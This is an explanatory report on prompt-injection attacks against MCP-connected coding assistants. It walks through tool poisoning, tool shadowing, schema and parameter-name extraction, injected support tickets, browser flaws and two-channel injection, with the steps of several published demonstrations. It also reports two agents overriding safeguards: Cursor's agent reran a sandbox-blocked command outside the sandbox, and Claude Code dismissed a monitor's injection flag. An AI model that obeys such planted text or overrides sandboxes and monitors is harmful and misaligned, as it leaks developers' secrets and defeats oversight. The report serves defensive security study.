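# Security of coding assistants connected to tools over MCP: leaks of private code and unsafe actions from poisoned tools

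## How coding assistants use tools over MCP, and what an attacker wants

A coding assistant, such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot or Claude Code, is a program that uses a language model to read and edit code, run commands and call tools for a developer. The earliest ones did little more than complete the line a programmer was typing. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date those completion tools to 2020–2022 and chat-based assistants to 2022–2024. The current generation, which dates from 2024, can open files, run shell commands and browse the web with little supervision.

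Many of these assistants connect to outside tools (issue trackers, databases, browsers, code repositories) through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Other vendors quickly adopted it, and products that support it now include ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Within about a year, the MCP Market directory listed more than 18,000 servers, according to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

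The US National Security Agency concluded in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that MCP was being adopted faster than its security model was being developed. It compared MCP to early web protocols, which also left a great deal to implementers. The worry with coding assistants is that the same program reads text from strangers, such as bug reports and web pages, and also has access to the developer's private code, passwords and command line. A stranger whose text can steer the program can make some use of the same access.

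### Clients, servers and built-in tools

The protocol's documents divide the system into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the developer uses, here the coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), clients run inside the host, which creates one for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server.

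Many MCP servers are small programs that run on the developer's own laptop. The client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, while it reaches a remote server over HTTP. Model Context Protocol documentation specifies that the messages mean the same thing either way.

A local server is ordinary software running under the developer's account. Illinois Tech tells its users that such a server runs "with your permissions", which lets a malicious one read files, SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines), access tokens and cloud credentials, or run any command. It can do all this without involving the language model. In *Security Best Practices*, the protocol's maintainers recommend but do not require that clients start local servers inside a sandbox, which limits the files, commands and network addresses a program can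 reach. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and receives what the client sends it, plus whatever access the developer has granted it to accounts elsewhere.

Assistants also come with built-in tools, which do not pass through MCP. The two that matter most here are file system access and the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer has connected the company's issue tracker through an MCP server and types a request to fix the bug in issue 214.

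The client sends a `tools/list` message to find out what the server can do, and the server replies with a list of its tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, each entry has a unique name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the parameters the tool accepts. The specification's example is a weather tool with a one-sentence description and one required parameter, the location. The issue tracker might offer a tool that takes an issue number.

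The client then copies these entries into the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. Huang and colleagues note that the specification does not require clients to validate a server's descriptions, and five of the seven clients they tested did not. A server can also add general instructions on how to use it to the context. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads tool names and server instructions into every session. Some clients load full descriptions only when the model needs them, a design known as progressive disclosure.

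The model reads the developer's request and the list of tools, then writes a call as structured text containing the name of a tool and a value for each parameter, here the number 214. The model does not execute the call itself. The client turns the text into a `tools/call` message and sends it to the right server. Before sending it, the client may ask the developer for approval. The specification says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, which in standards language is a recommendation rather than a requirement ("MUST").

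The server looks up the issue and sends back a tool result, which can contain text, images, audio, links or whole files. The client adds the result to the context and the model runs again. With the bug report in its context, the model might call the built-in file tool to open the login code, then edit the code, then use the shell to run the tests. The client adds each result to the context before the model runs again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of calling a tool.

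The MCP specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. The server can notify the client of a change, and the client then fetches the new list. (The July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, so each request now stands alone, but the order of events is the same.) The specification requires servers to validate their inputs and sanitize their outputs, but only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. This arrangement works for careless servers, but not for hostile ones, whose operators have no intention of following the requirements.

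Under MCP's design, the host keeps the full conversation history, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This isolation protects the connections, but it does not extend to the model's context, which holds text from every server. When the model writes the arguments for a database query, the bug report is still in its context, so text from one server can influence what the assistant sends to another, even though the two servers never exchange a message.

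### A compact notation

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, studied six assistants and described all of them with the same three symbols, (*L*, *T*, Σ). *L* is the language model, *T* the set of tools and Σ the context. The tools divide into built-in ones and external ones, such as those a developer adds over MCP:

*T* = *T*<sub>built</sub> ∪ *T*<sub>ext</sub>

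Each tool *t* has a description *desc<sub>t</sub>* and takes a list of named arguments *args<sub>t</sub>*. Running it gives a result, *r<sub>t</sub>* = *t*(*args<sub>t</sub>*). After each call the assistant appends three things to the context:

Σ ← Σ + (*desc<sub>t</sub>*, *args<sub>t</sub>*, *r<sub>t</sub>*)

In that triple, the server's author writes the description, *desc<sub>t</sub>*. The server also produces the result, *r<sub>t</sub>*, often by passing on text that somebody else wrote, such as the text of issue 214. The model writes only the arguments, *args<sub>t</sub>*, which are sent to the server. An outsider's text therefore reaches the model through *desc<sub>t</sub>* and *r<sub>t</sub>*, and private text can leak to the server through *args<sub>t</sub>*.

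As a simplification, the notation adds a tool's description to Σ when the model calls the tool. A client usually adds the descriptions earlier, after it receives the tool list and before the model has called anything, so the context can include text from a tool that the model never uses.

Xie and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no administrator rights and cannot alter *L*, edit Σ directly or call anything in *T*<sub>built</sub>. The shell is in *T*<sub>built</sub>, so an attacker who controls an external tool can run shell commands only by using text to get *L* to write the call.

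### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it is in material that the assistant reads while working for someone else. Indirect injection is the main concern with coding assistants, because the user is the victim.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is harmful. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database engine separately, so that the engine never executes the text, whatever it contains.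 A language model can't enforce that separation because it takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next. In the article's example, recruiting software uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, which reaches the model in the same sequence as the software's own instructions.

MCP messages have separate typed fields for descriptions, arguments and results. The client's code uses these types, but the model receives the contents as text, so MCP does not restore the missing boundary between data and instructions. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a server's response as "data to the protocol but instructions to the LLM".

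Model makers use special markers to separate the developer's words from the model's private reasoning and from tool results, and they train the model to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured whether these labels survive inside the model. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped copies of each in the markers for five roles, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

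They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85 percent probability when the markers were correct, 83 percent when they were removed, and 85 percent when the entire conversation was wrapped in the user's markers. The result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers.

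The pattern seen in one small model's gardening chat also appeared in other models, and it was associated with how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70 percent when it measured the most.

In the same paper, however, all but one of the models ignored a plain fake command hidden in a web page at least 98 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models recognize familiar attacks rather than the true source of the text, in which case unfamiliar wording should get through. They cite studies in which persistent human attackers reached success rates near 100 percent on models with almost perfect benchmark scores. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) fits that explanation. In its tests, agents that edit configuration files refused an overt version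 of a harmful request but did not refuse a version that would have looked normal in a real work ticket.

So "cannot reliably" is about the right strength. Better training may narrow the gap. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes several lines of research on firmer separation, such as regions of the context that the model can read but that cannot authorize an action. It describes today's delimiters and role labels as useful practice, but not a hard security boundary. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can always trick into misusing its privileges, and planning for a worst case in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

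### What is at stake

The most obvious target for an attacker is source code, which a coding assistant must read to be useful. Design documents come next, because developers connect assistants to much more than repositories. For example, Anthropic suggests using MCP in Claude Code to update an email template from designs that colleagues have posted in the company's chat. An assistant with that access can also read whatever else people discuss there.

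Keys and tokens are smaller than private code and often more valuable to an attacker. A developer's machine commonly holds credentials for code hosting, cloud accounts and databases, and an attacker who copies them can use them without the assistant.

Attackers also want an assistant's permission to change and publish software. The NSA describes how a user of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, grants its tools blanket permission to act on the user's behalf. The tools may then read and write across private and public repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy private content into a public repository without the user's knowledge. Write access also threatens people outside the company, because whatever goes into a product reaches everyone who installs it. Maloyan and Namiot list inserting backdoors and vulnerable code among the attacker's objectives. A harmful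 change need not look like sabotage. In *Nothing Breaks*, the asset to protect is a system's configured use of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An attacker who gets an assistant to weaken that setting steals nothing at the time, but the change could allow theft later.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) adds the model's prompts and context to the list of assets. Midway through a task, the context can hold excerpts from private files and command output. It also contains the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model. Xie and colleagues treat the system prompt as an early target because an attacker who knows how an assistant describes its tools can tailor the next step of the attack.

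When the model runs on its provider's computers, the assistant sends the context there at every step, including private code. This happens in normal use and raises a separate privacy question from the attacks discussed here, which send code to someone the company using the assistant did not choose. The company can settle by contract with its chosen provider how long the provider keeps the data and whether it trains on them.

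### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can get text in front of the model from four positions, which differ in cost and in how much they offer.

An attacker who writes the server has the most control. They write the tool descriptions and results, which can carry instructions to the model, and receive the arguments, which can carry private data out. Putting malicious instructions in a description is called tool poisoning. If the server runs locally, the attacker's code also runs under the developer's account and can do harm without deceiving the model. But somebody has to install the server first. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can trick the victim into connecting, and Huang and colleagues assume that users may connect unknowingly. Once the server is connected, the developer does not have to ask for the malicious tool, because according to Xie and colleagues any harmless request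 that leads the assistant to use tools is enough.

A hijacker takes over a server that people already use, for instance by stealing its maintainer's account. The hijacker then has the same technical powers as someone who writes a malicious server, but doesn't need to persuade users to trust it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) surveys servers that change while keeping the same name, and the NSA warns that a server a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or data access without new approval. An attacker who intercepts the traffic between a client and a remote server gains much the same advantages. Maloyan and Namiot rank this kind of attacker as the most sophisticated.

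The third position takes almost no effort to reach. The server is honest, and the attacker writes something that one of its tools will return, such as a bug report, a comment or a web page. Anyone who can open an issue on a public repository can do this. The attacker controls only part of *r<sub>t</sub>* and does not receive the arguments, so stealing data takes a further step that sends it somewhere the attacker can read. *Agent Smith in Action* assumes honest servers throughout, and notes that a client may treat their outputs as trustworthy when nothing checks where the content came from. Reviewing the server's code would not help, because the attack is not in the code. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic warns about servers like these, which fetch outside content.

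Last, the attacker may have written a file in a project that the developer opens. The file can be a README, a comment in the source code, the documentation of a software package the project depends on, or a rules file, which gives assistants standing instructions about the project's conventions. Rules files are the most dangerous, because the assistant loads them as configuration and is meant to obey them. The assistant reads files with its built-in file tool, so the attack doesn't need an MCP server, though the model may use MCP tools once the text is in its context. In *Nothing Breaks*, write access to a single file can be enough for the attacker, who cannot call tools, follow the model's reasoning or learn whether the attempt succeeded.

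## Malicious instructions in tool descriptions

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that works on AI agent security. The company demonstrated the attack on Cursor with a tool that added two numbers.

### The addition tool

The tool took two numbers and a piece of free text labelled as a side note, but its code ignored the side note and returned the sum. The description opened with a plain sentence about adding numbers. Below that, a block marked as important instructed the model to read Cursor's MCP configuration file before using the tool and copy the contents into the side note, on the pretext that the tool would not work otherwise. It asked for the developer's private SSH key in the same way. It also instructed the model not to mention the files and to talk about the mathematics of addition while it read them.

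The configuration file is worth stealing because developers typically keep the credentials for their other MCP servers in it, and these can give an attacker access to several accounts.

With the server connected, the researchers asked Cursor to add two numbers. The model read the configuration file and the private key, then wrote a tool call that contained the two numbers and, in the side note, the contents of both files. Cursor's approval dialog showed a short form of the tool's name, and even the expanded view did not show the full input, so the key never appeared on the screen. After the user approved the call, the server received the numbers and the contents of both files, and the user got back a sum with some remarks on arithmetic.

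In the notation introduced earlier, the instructions came in through *desc<sub>t</sub>* and the secrets went out through *args<sub>t</sub>*. Nothing malfunctioned along the way.

### Why the model complied

A malicious tool description can influence the model before the user has a chance to refuse a tool call. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this early loading of descriptions "line jumping". For *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, a researcher got Claude to print the part of its system prompt that lists the tools. It included the titles, descriptions and parameter names from the server alongside the vendor's own standing instructions. The researcher then wrote a description that asked for a pirate joke and told the model not to call the tool afterwards. Once the tool was enabled, Claude told the joke without calling it.

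The model also needs tool descriptions to use tools correctly. A description may give the date format a tool expects, or require the model to look up a project number before filing a report. A false precondition looks much like a real one, and Invariant Labs notes that developers train models to follow such text precisely.

Participants in an April 2025 Hacker News discussion, *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, argued about whether a model could keep instructions separate from other text. Some wanted a strict rule that outside text is never an instruction. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers behind the Invariant Labs report, answered that an assistant asked to install a library has to follow the library's README. Another commenter replied that the README should count as information of the form "if your goal is X, then Y will achieve it", which leaves the model to judge whether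 Y serves X. That is a sensible standard, but the poisoned description already has this form: to get the sum, first read these files. The standard therefore protects the user only if the model detects that addition does not require an SSH key. In April 2025, the model in Cursor did not. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test that November with almost the same text, three of seven clients refused, and Cursor again sent the files. A pretext better suited to the tool would be harder to detect.

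The model receives a tool's full description, but the user usually sees only a summary. According to *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue of documented MCP exploits, the protocol still did not require clients to show descriptions as of March 2026. Showing them offers limited protection because instructions can be hidden in the text. Embrace The Red hid an instruction in invisible Unicode characters. The description looked harmless in Claude's interface, but when the user asked for the message of the day, Claude called a different tool first. The catalogue also records a Trail of Bits demonstration in Claude Code that used terminal colour codes to make the text the same colour as its background.

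The weakness is older than MCP. Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that it arises whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text. Embrace The Red got the same effect from an interface description in ChatGPT's earlier system for connecting outside services. MCP adds a way for clients to fetch descriptions from a server at run time, so text from many strangers can easily reach the model.

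### Tool shadowing

In its other experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending e-mail and a malicious server with the same addition tool as before. The addition tool's new description said that the e-mail tool must send every message to a certain address to avoid a technical problem, and that the system would extract the real recipient from the message body. It also told the model not to bother the user with this detail.

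In tool shadowing, one server's tool description changes how the assistant uses another server's tool. The researchers asked Cursor to send an email to a recipient they named, and Cursor sent it to the attacker's address instead. The change was visible only in the arguments of the tool call, not in the model's messages.

The addition tool's description (*desc<sub>add</sub>*) is already in the context when the model writes the arguments for the e-mail tool (*args<sub>email</sub>*), so it can alter them without the model ever calling the addition tool. The e-mail server then receives a valid request from an authorized client and carries it out, since it cannot detect that the address is wrong. The attacker collects the message from a mailbox, and the malicious server receives nothing.

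*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern implicit tool poisoning. The poisoned tool is not used, and a legitimate tool with more privileges does the harm, so the attack is hard to catch by monitoring what tools do. If the server was also harmless when it was approved and changed the description only afterward (a rug pull), the session log would show only trusted tools.

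Trail of Bits used a tool description to alter shell commands. The description claimed that the user's computer ran an obscure relative of Linux on which every command needs a particular prefix. The prefix was a command that lets anyone with an account on the machine read and write to the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other clients tested followed the instruction while using other tools. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an instruction that takes effect only when the user types a chosen phrase. The model then forwards the conversation to the attacker. An attacker could also use text that looks like an API key as the trigger, to collect only valuable conversations.

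Some attackers will want the model to call their tool more often than the user needs. Huang and colleagues tested a tool description containing a claim of priority over all other servers and an instruction to run its tool before any of theirs. Cursor followed the instruction, and the tool logged which tools the developer used and the request that led to each call.

Progressive disclosure should weaken shadowing somewhat, because the full description of an unneeded tool may never enter the context. But the client still loads tool names, and Embrace The Red notes that a name, which can be up to 64 characters long, can also contain an instruction.

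### Parameter names and schemas

The prose description is only one of the fields a server supplies. Kosman (2025), of the security company CyberArk, moved the malicious instruction into other parts of the addition tool's schema, one at a time, and ran each version in Cursor. *Poison everywhere* calls this technique full-schema poisoning.

Putting the instruction in a parameter's type field failed because Cursor checks types and rejected the schema as invalid. When the next version put it in the list of required parameters, the model tried to follow it, but Cursor blocked the call because it contained an unrecognized parameter. This was a partial success for the attacker, since a client with looser checks might have allowed the call. Putting the instruction in an invented field that the tool's definition did not need worked completely. The last version also worked completely, with a clean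 description and no instruction. It had only a parameter whose name described the contents of the user's SSH key, and the model read the key and put it in that parameter.

Pearcy (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, found in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* that parameter names could also be used to extract information already in the model's context. Pearcy added parameters to an addition tool in Claude Desktop and named each one after the information it was meant to extract. Claude filled them in with the conversation so far, its system prompt, its reasoning, and the tools available from every connected server. With longer names, Claude also included the inputs and results of all earlier tool calls in the session, including calls to other servers. The material appears to be genuine, because the reasoning was very similar to what Claude displayed when asked to think aloud, and the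 system prompt closely resembled versions already in circulation. The method was not fully reliable, since Claude's responses varied and finding names that worked took some persistence.

In a follow-up, *Beyond MCP*, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) obtained system prompts from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and from Cursor running four different models. They typed the fake function definitions and a request to call the function directly into the chat, so the test did not involve a malicious server. The result is better evidence that models generally tend to fill in whatever a parameter's name describes than that the attack works over MCP.

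This matters for anyone who reviews tools by reading their descriptions. In Kosman's last version there was no suspicious sentence to find.

### Whether approval stops it

Requiring the developer to approve each call may not prevent an attack if the dialog hides some of the call's arguments. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the developer gave approval without being shown everything. A dialog that showed every argument would have revealed both the SSH key and the wrong e-mail address to anyone who read it, so much of the problem was poor design.

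Even dialogs that show every parameter can hide stolen data from the user. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline include every parameter but make the user scroll sideways to read long values. Willison describes a later Invariant Labs demonstration that exploits sideways scrolling in Cursor. A poisoned description had the model forward a user's WhatsApp history inside an ordinary message, after a long run of blank space. Cursor hid its horizontal scrollbar by default, so the user saw only a short greeting and a button to run the tool. The attack also changed the recipient's number, which was visible, but only a careful user would check it. An attacker can also have the model encode the stolen text so that it resembles technical data.

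Many tool calls run without a confirmation dialog. Trail of Bits notes that Cursor and similar editors let users turn on automatic execution of commands, and Embrace The Red found that Claude asked permission for MCP tools but not for Anthropic's built-in ones, such as search. In Pearcy's test, the description of the addition tool included an instruction to create a file with another server's tool if the user declined the call. The user declined, and Claude created the file without asking.

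Even a perfect dialog covers only tool calls, and a description can also cause harm through the model's ordinary output. Trail of Bits gives the example of a description that leads the model to write code with subtle security flaws. It did not report testing this, but the pirate joke illustrates the mechanism. Although the developer could catch the flaws by reading the code, Trail of Bits doubts that this offers much protection, because people tend to ask assistants for help at the edge of their expertise, where they are least able to recognize bad code.

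### Whether this is just malware

In the Hacker News discussion, the commenter anaisbetts argued that these attacks cross no privilege boundary, because a local server can already read the SSH keys without tricking a model into doing it. The same complaint would apply to packages from npm, the JavaScript package registry, or Visual Studio Code extensions.

A malicious local server that runs without a sandbox can steal files with its own code, so it doesn't need a poisoned tool description. This applies even to the original demonstration, whose server ran on the researcher's own machine. A few lines of ordinary code in the addition function would have fetched the key more reliably than the model did. In this setting, the poisoned description mostly helps hide the attack. Someone who inspects the code finds a function that adds two numbers, and a monitor on the machine records the assistant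 opening files, which it does routinely.

Several people replied that many servers are remote. A remote server's code cannot open a file on the developer's laptop, but the assistant can, and a poisoned description gets the assistant to read the file and send it to the server. One commenter described a developer who gives the assistant access to an SSH key and also connects it to an unknown company's weather tool. The developer may not realize that the company can now obtain the key.

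Sandboxing a local server does not fully protect against malicious descriptions either. Tran (2025) develops hyper-mcp, which runs each tool in a sandbox with no access to files or the network unless the tool declares that it needs it. Tran says hyper-mcp is still open to tool shadowing. The sandbox confines the tool's code, but the model must still read the tool's description to know what the tool is for. The description of an addition tool with no network access could therefore still cause the model to redirect a developer's e-mail.

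| Where the server runs | What its own code can reach | What a poisoned description adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine, no sandbox | Whatever the developer's account can reach | Little new access, but better concealment |
| Developer's machine, in a sandbox | Only what the sandbox permits | The assistant's files, commands and other tools |
| Remote machine | What the client sends, and any accounts the developer has linked to it | The assistant's files, commands and other tools |

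Microsoft (2026) illustrates the remote case with a scenario about a finance team's agent, which isn't a coding assistant but works the same way. The agent can query the company's vendor records and uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. A change to that server's tool description adds an instruction to gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the next request, supposedly as a fraud check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the invoices under the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to the server, which the company has approved. The server keeps the summary and returns a plausible answer. The server's operator has no access to the company's systems and installs no software on them, and the agent takes only steps it is allowed to take. Although this scenario is an illustration, Microsoft says attackers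 have been observed using such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026. It doesn't name any affected organization.

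## Malicious instructions in what tools return

Tool descriptions are only a small part of what servers send to the model. Results come back after every call and can be as long as a whole file. Nobody can review them in advance, because they don't exist until the tool runs. An attacker's text can get into the results when a legitimate tool fetches something an outsider wrote, such as a support ticket or a web page, or when a malicious tool returns text its own author wrote to steer the assistant.

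### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase provides databases for web applications, and its MCP server lets an assistant query and change them. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an outsider could file a support ticket to steal secrets from a company that uses Supabase. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) quotes their account of the set-up.

The company keeps its support messages in the same database as its private tables. Row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user can see, protects the private tables. A developer has connected Cursor to the database through the MCP server, which uses an administrative role that bypasses those rules. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets.

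The attacker's ticket contains a passage telling the assistant to read a private table of integration tokens (credentials for connecting to other services) and post its contents as a new message in the same ticket. Cursor has to read the tickets to list them, so the passage enters the context as part of a tool result. If the model follows these instructions, it writes one database query that reads the tokens and another that inserts them among the support messages. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

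The attacker could write tickets and read the replies, and the assistant could read and write everything. The same ticket therefore carried the instructions to the assistant and the tokens back to the attacker.

Willison calls the Supabase case an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may be malicious, and a way to send data out. Most attacks of this kind depend on a user combining several servers, but Supabase's server provided all three by itself, as GitHub's had in an earlier attack that started from a public issue.

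Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. It also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, though it agreed that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mostly about the word "bypass", since the rules worked as designed but didn't apply to the role the assistant was using.

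Supabase conceded that the set-up could be realistic. The post's author had at first wanted to dispute this, since a careful team would keep an assistant away from live customer data. But many people who build software with AI work alone and have only a live database.

Supabase had already wrapped its results in a warning not to follow commands inside the data, tested the wrapper on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. According to the company, these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. This is to be expected, because the warning is just more text in the model's context.

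Supabase's main advice is never to connect an assistant to production data. It also recommends turning on read-only mode by default, which runs queries as a database user that cannot write. In the ticket attack, this mode would have stopped the assistant from posting the tokens but not from reading them. An assistant that also has a browser or a chat tool may be able to send the tokens out through that tool. Supabase still regards prompt injection as the main concern in read-only mode.

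An outsider can plant instructions without having access to the system that the assistant reads. In a blog post, Tal describes an attack on a developer who uses Cursor with an MCP server for Jira, an issue tracker. The attacker e-mails the company's support team, and the e-mail becomes a Jira ticket that looks like any other. When Cursor later fetches the ticket to help the developer work on it, the text includes hidden instructions to retrieve login tokens.

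### Web pages and built-in browsers

Many assistants now include a browser, which they use to preview the application they are building or to read documentation. Although the browser is built in, what the assistant reads on a page enters its context like any other tool result. On 29 October 2026, the security company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers of five products: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's editor VS Code and Claude Desktop. It named the pattern EMBRACE.

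An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read other files, and only the browser can write the address bar. The vendors of these coding tools had loosened the restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the assistant could preview local projects and see what was in a tab. In each product, the researchers found that one of these rules no longer held.

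The attack on Cursor is the closest to the Supabase ticket. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cursor's browser gave every website an interface for pushing content directly into the panel where the developer writes to the agent. The researchers' page displayed a harmless-looking setup button with instructions for the agent hidden behind it. The agent followed these instructions to assemble a command that would install a software package, then asked for permission to run it, which the developer could grant just by pressing Enter. The package's installation script then started a program, which in the test was the calculator.

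Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent ran it again without the sandbox, although the page contained no instruction to do so. It apparently treated the block as a technical obstacle to the task. The researchers say that whether the attack works depends on the model.

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the flaw let one local file read the rest of the disk. The researchers prepared a project that looked like a financial report. When a developer asks the assistant to set it up as the README describes, the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. If the developer clicks the link, a script on the page searches the disk and sends out what it finds. On the researchers' machine, it collected SSH keys, configuration files containing secrets, and npm tokens. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted the page to its project folder but did not restrict background scripts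 that the page started. Codex had no such restriction on the page.

The model plays a much smaller part here. It passes on a link that the README led it to, and the developer trusts the link because it comes from the assistant, but the script steals the data. A better browser would have fixed the flaw, but a model that resisted every injected instruction would not. The model matters more in Cursor. The fix can close the special interface, but the agent will still read web pages, where an attacker can still leave instructions for it.

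Copilot's browser let a page report a false address. The address bar could show the address of GitHub's login page while the attacker's page was open, which could help the attacker steal passwords. The agent received the false address too, so trusting only pages from certain sites would not have protected it.

| Product | Flaw | Response by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a command | Fixed on 1 October, three weeks after the report, without a security advisory |
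| GitHub Copilot | A page could show a false address | Fixed on 13 October, before the researchers reported it |
| OpenAI Codex | A local page could read other files on the disk | No reply to the researchers' July report and no fix; OpenAI told The Register that it was working on one |
| VS Code | A local page could read other files on the disk | Microsoft declined the report; no fix |
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read other files on the disk | Anthropic declined the report but accepted a similar one from another company; no public word on a fix |

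Microsoft and Anthropic both pointed to Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that the prompt offers "zero protection to the user". Developers have to accept it to use an assistant in the project, so everyone does. Cornelißen points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and benefits from the publicity, but also found the technical details well documented, and two of the vendors have fixed the flaws in their products.

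### A malicious tool that writes its own results

An attacker who runs the server can use a tool's description and its result together, as Xie and colleagues did to get assistants to run shell commands. In their method, which they call two-channel prompt injection, the description gets the model to call the tool, and the result contains instructions for what to do next.

The developer in the researchers' tests asked for a maze game, which requires no outside tool, so the description had to give the model a reason to call the tool. The researchers presented it as part of the system's start-up, which the model had to complete before it replied or used anything else. They included examples of right and wrong behaviour that imitated the assistant's system prompt, which they had extracted beforehand. They also wrote that start-up had two stages, calling this tool and then running a command, and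 claimed that the assistant was working in a special sandbox where commands were safe.

After the model called the tool, the result repeated the claims that start-up was under way and that the command was harmless. It then instructed the model to run the command with the assistant's shell tool, which it identified by its real name. The command downloads a script from the internet and runs it.

The researchers gave all six assistants much the same text. They adapted it by changing the name of the shell tool, avoiding wording that made a particular assistant refuse, and copying the formatting of that assistant's system prompt.

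Xie and colleagues give two reasons why an instruction should influence a model more in a tool's result than in its description. First, the client normally adds a result at the end of the context, immediately before the model chooses its next step, while the description is much further back. Second, the model is more likely to expect instructions in a result. It tends to treat a description as data, because descriptions are documentation for choosing a tool. A result may also be pure data, such as database rows, but legitimate tools often use results to signal that the model can move on to the next step, so an instruction to run a command doesn't look out of place.

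The point about expectations can only be true to a degree, since Invariant Labs' addition tool got Cursor to leak an SSH key using only instructions in the tool's description. But the researchers tested the two positions against each other by comparing the two-channel version with a single description containing the content of both messages. On the older releases, the two-channel version succeeded more often with every combination of assistant and model.

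This is good evidence that using the tool result helps the attack, but it does not establish why. The two-channel version also repeats its story, and the model has already carried out the first stage of the supposed start-up when the result arrives. Either could make the command more persuasive, regardless of where the text appears in the context.

The start-up story could also lead an agent to disregard a warning. Claude Code, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed the command to a smaller model for a safety check. The smaller model saw only the command, not the story, and correctly flagged it as an injection. The main model, which had read the story, dismissed the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. Like Cursor's agent with its sandbox, it was able to override a safeguard.

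Newer releases of Cursor and Claude Code use progressive disclosure, which weakens the two-channel attack because the model may never read the description meant to get the tool called. Xie and colleagues also found that some newer models are more likely to refuse instructions in a tool's result. Only this greater tendency to refuse helps against attacks like the Supabase ticket, where the developer's own request triggers the tool call and the attacker doesn't need a description.

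### Vetting servers

A company can require its security staff to approve each MCP server before developers install it. A reviewer may catch a malicious tool by noticing a strange claim about start-up in its description or by finding the planted instruction in its code. A remote server is harder to vet because the reviewer usually cannot see its code, and the operator can return harmless results during the review and harmful ones later.

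A reviewer will find nothing malicious in a server that works as intended. Supabase's server is open source and comes from the company that makes the database, and in the ticket attack it returned the rows the assistant had requested.

It is more useful to ask who can write the text that a server returns. For the Jira server in Tal's example, that includes anyone who can e-mail the support team. For a browser, it is anyone with a website. Sources that seem internal can also contain text written by strangers. For example, an error log may record what visitors typed into a form.

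The server's operator can filter the text its tools return, but only to a limited extent. A support tool that withheld customers' messages would be useless, and many of those messages legitimately contain instructions. A good bug report lists the steps to reproduce the problem, and a developer who asks an assistant to fix the bug usually wants it to follow them. The filter would have to distinguish those steps from an attacker's, which may look just as reasonable, without any information about what the developer intends.

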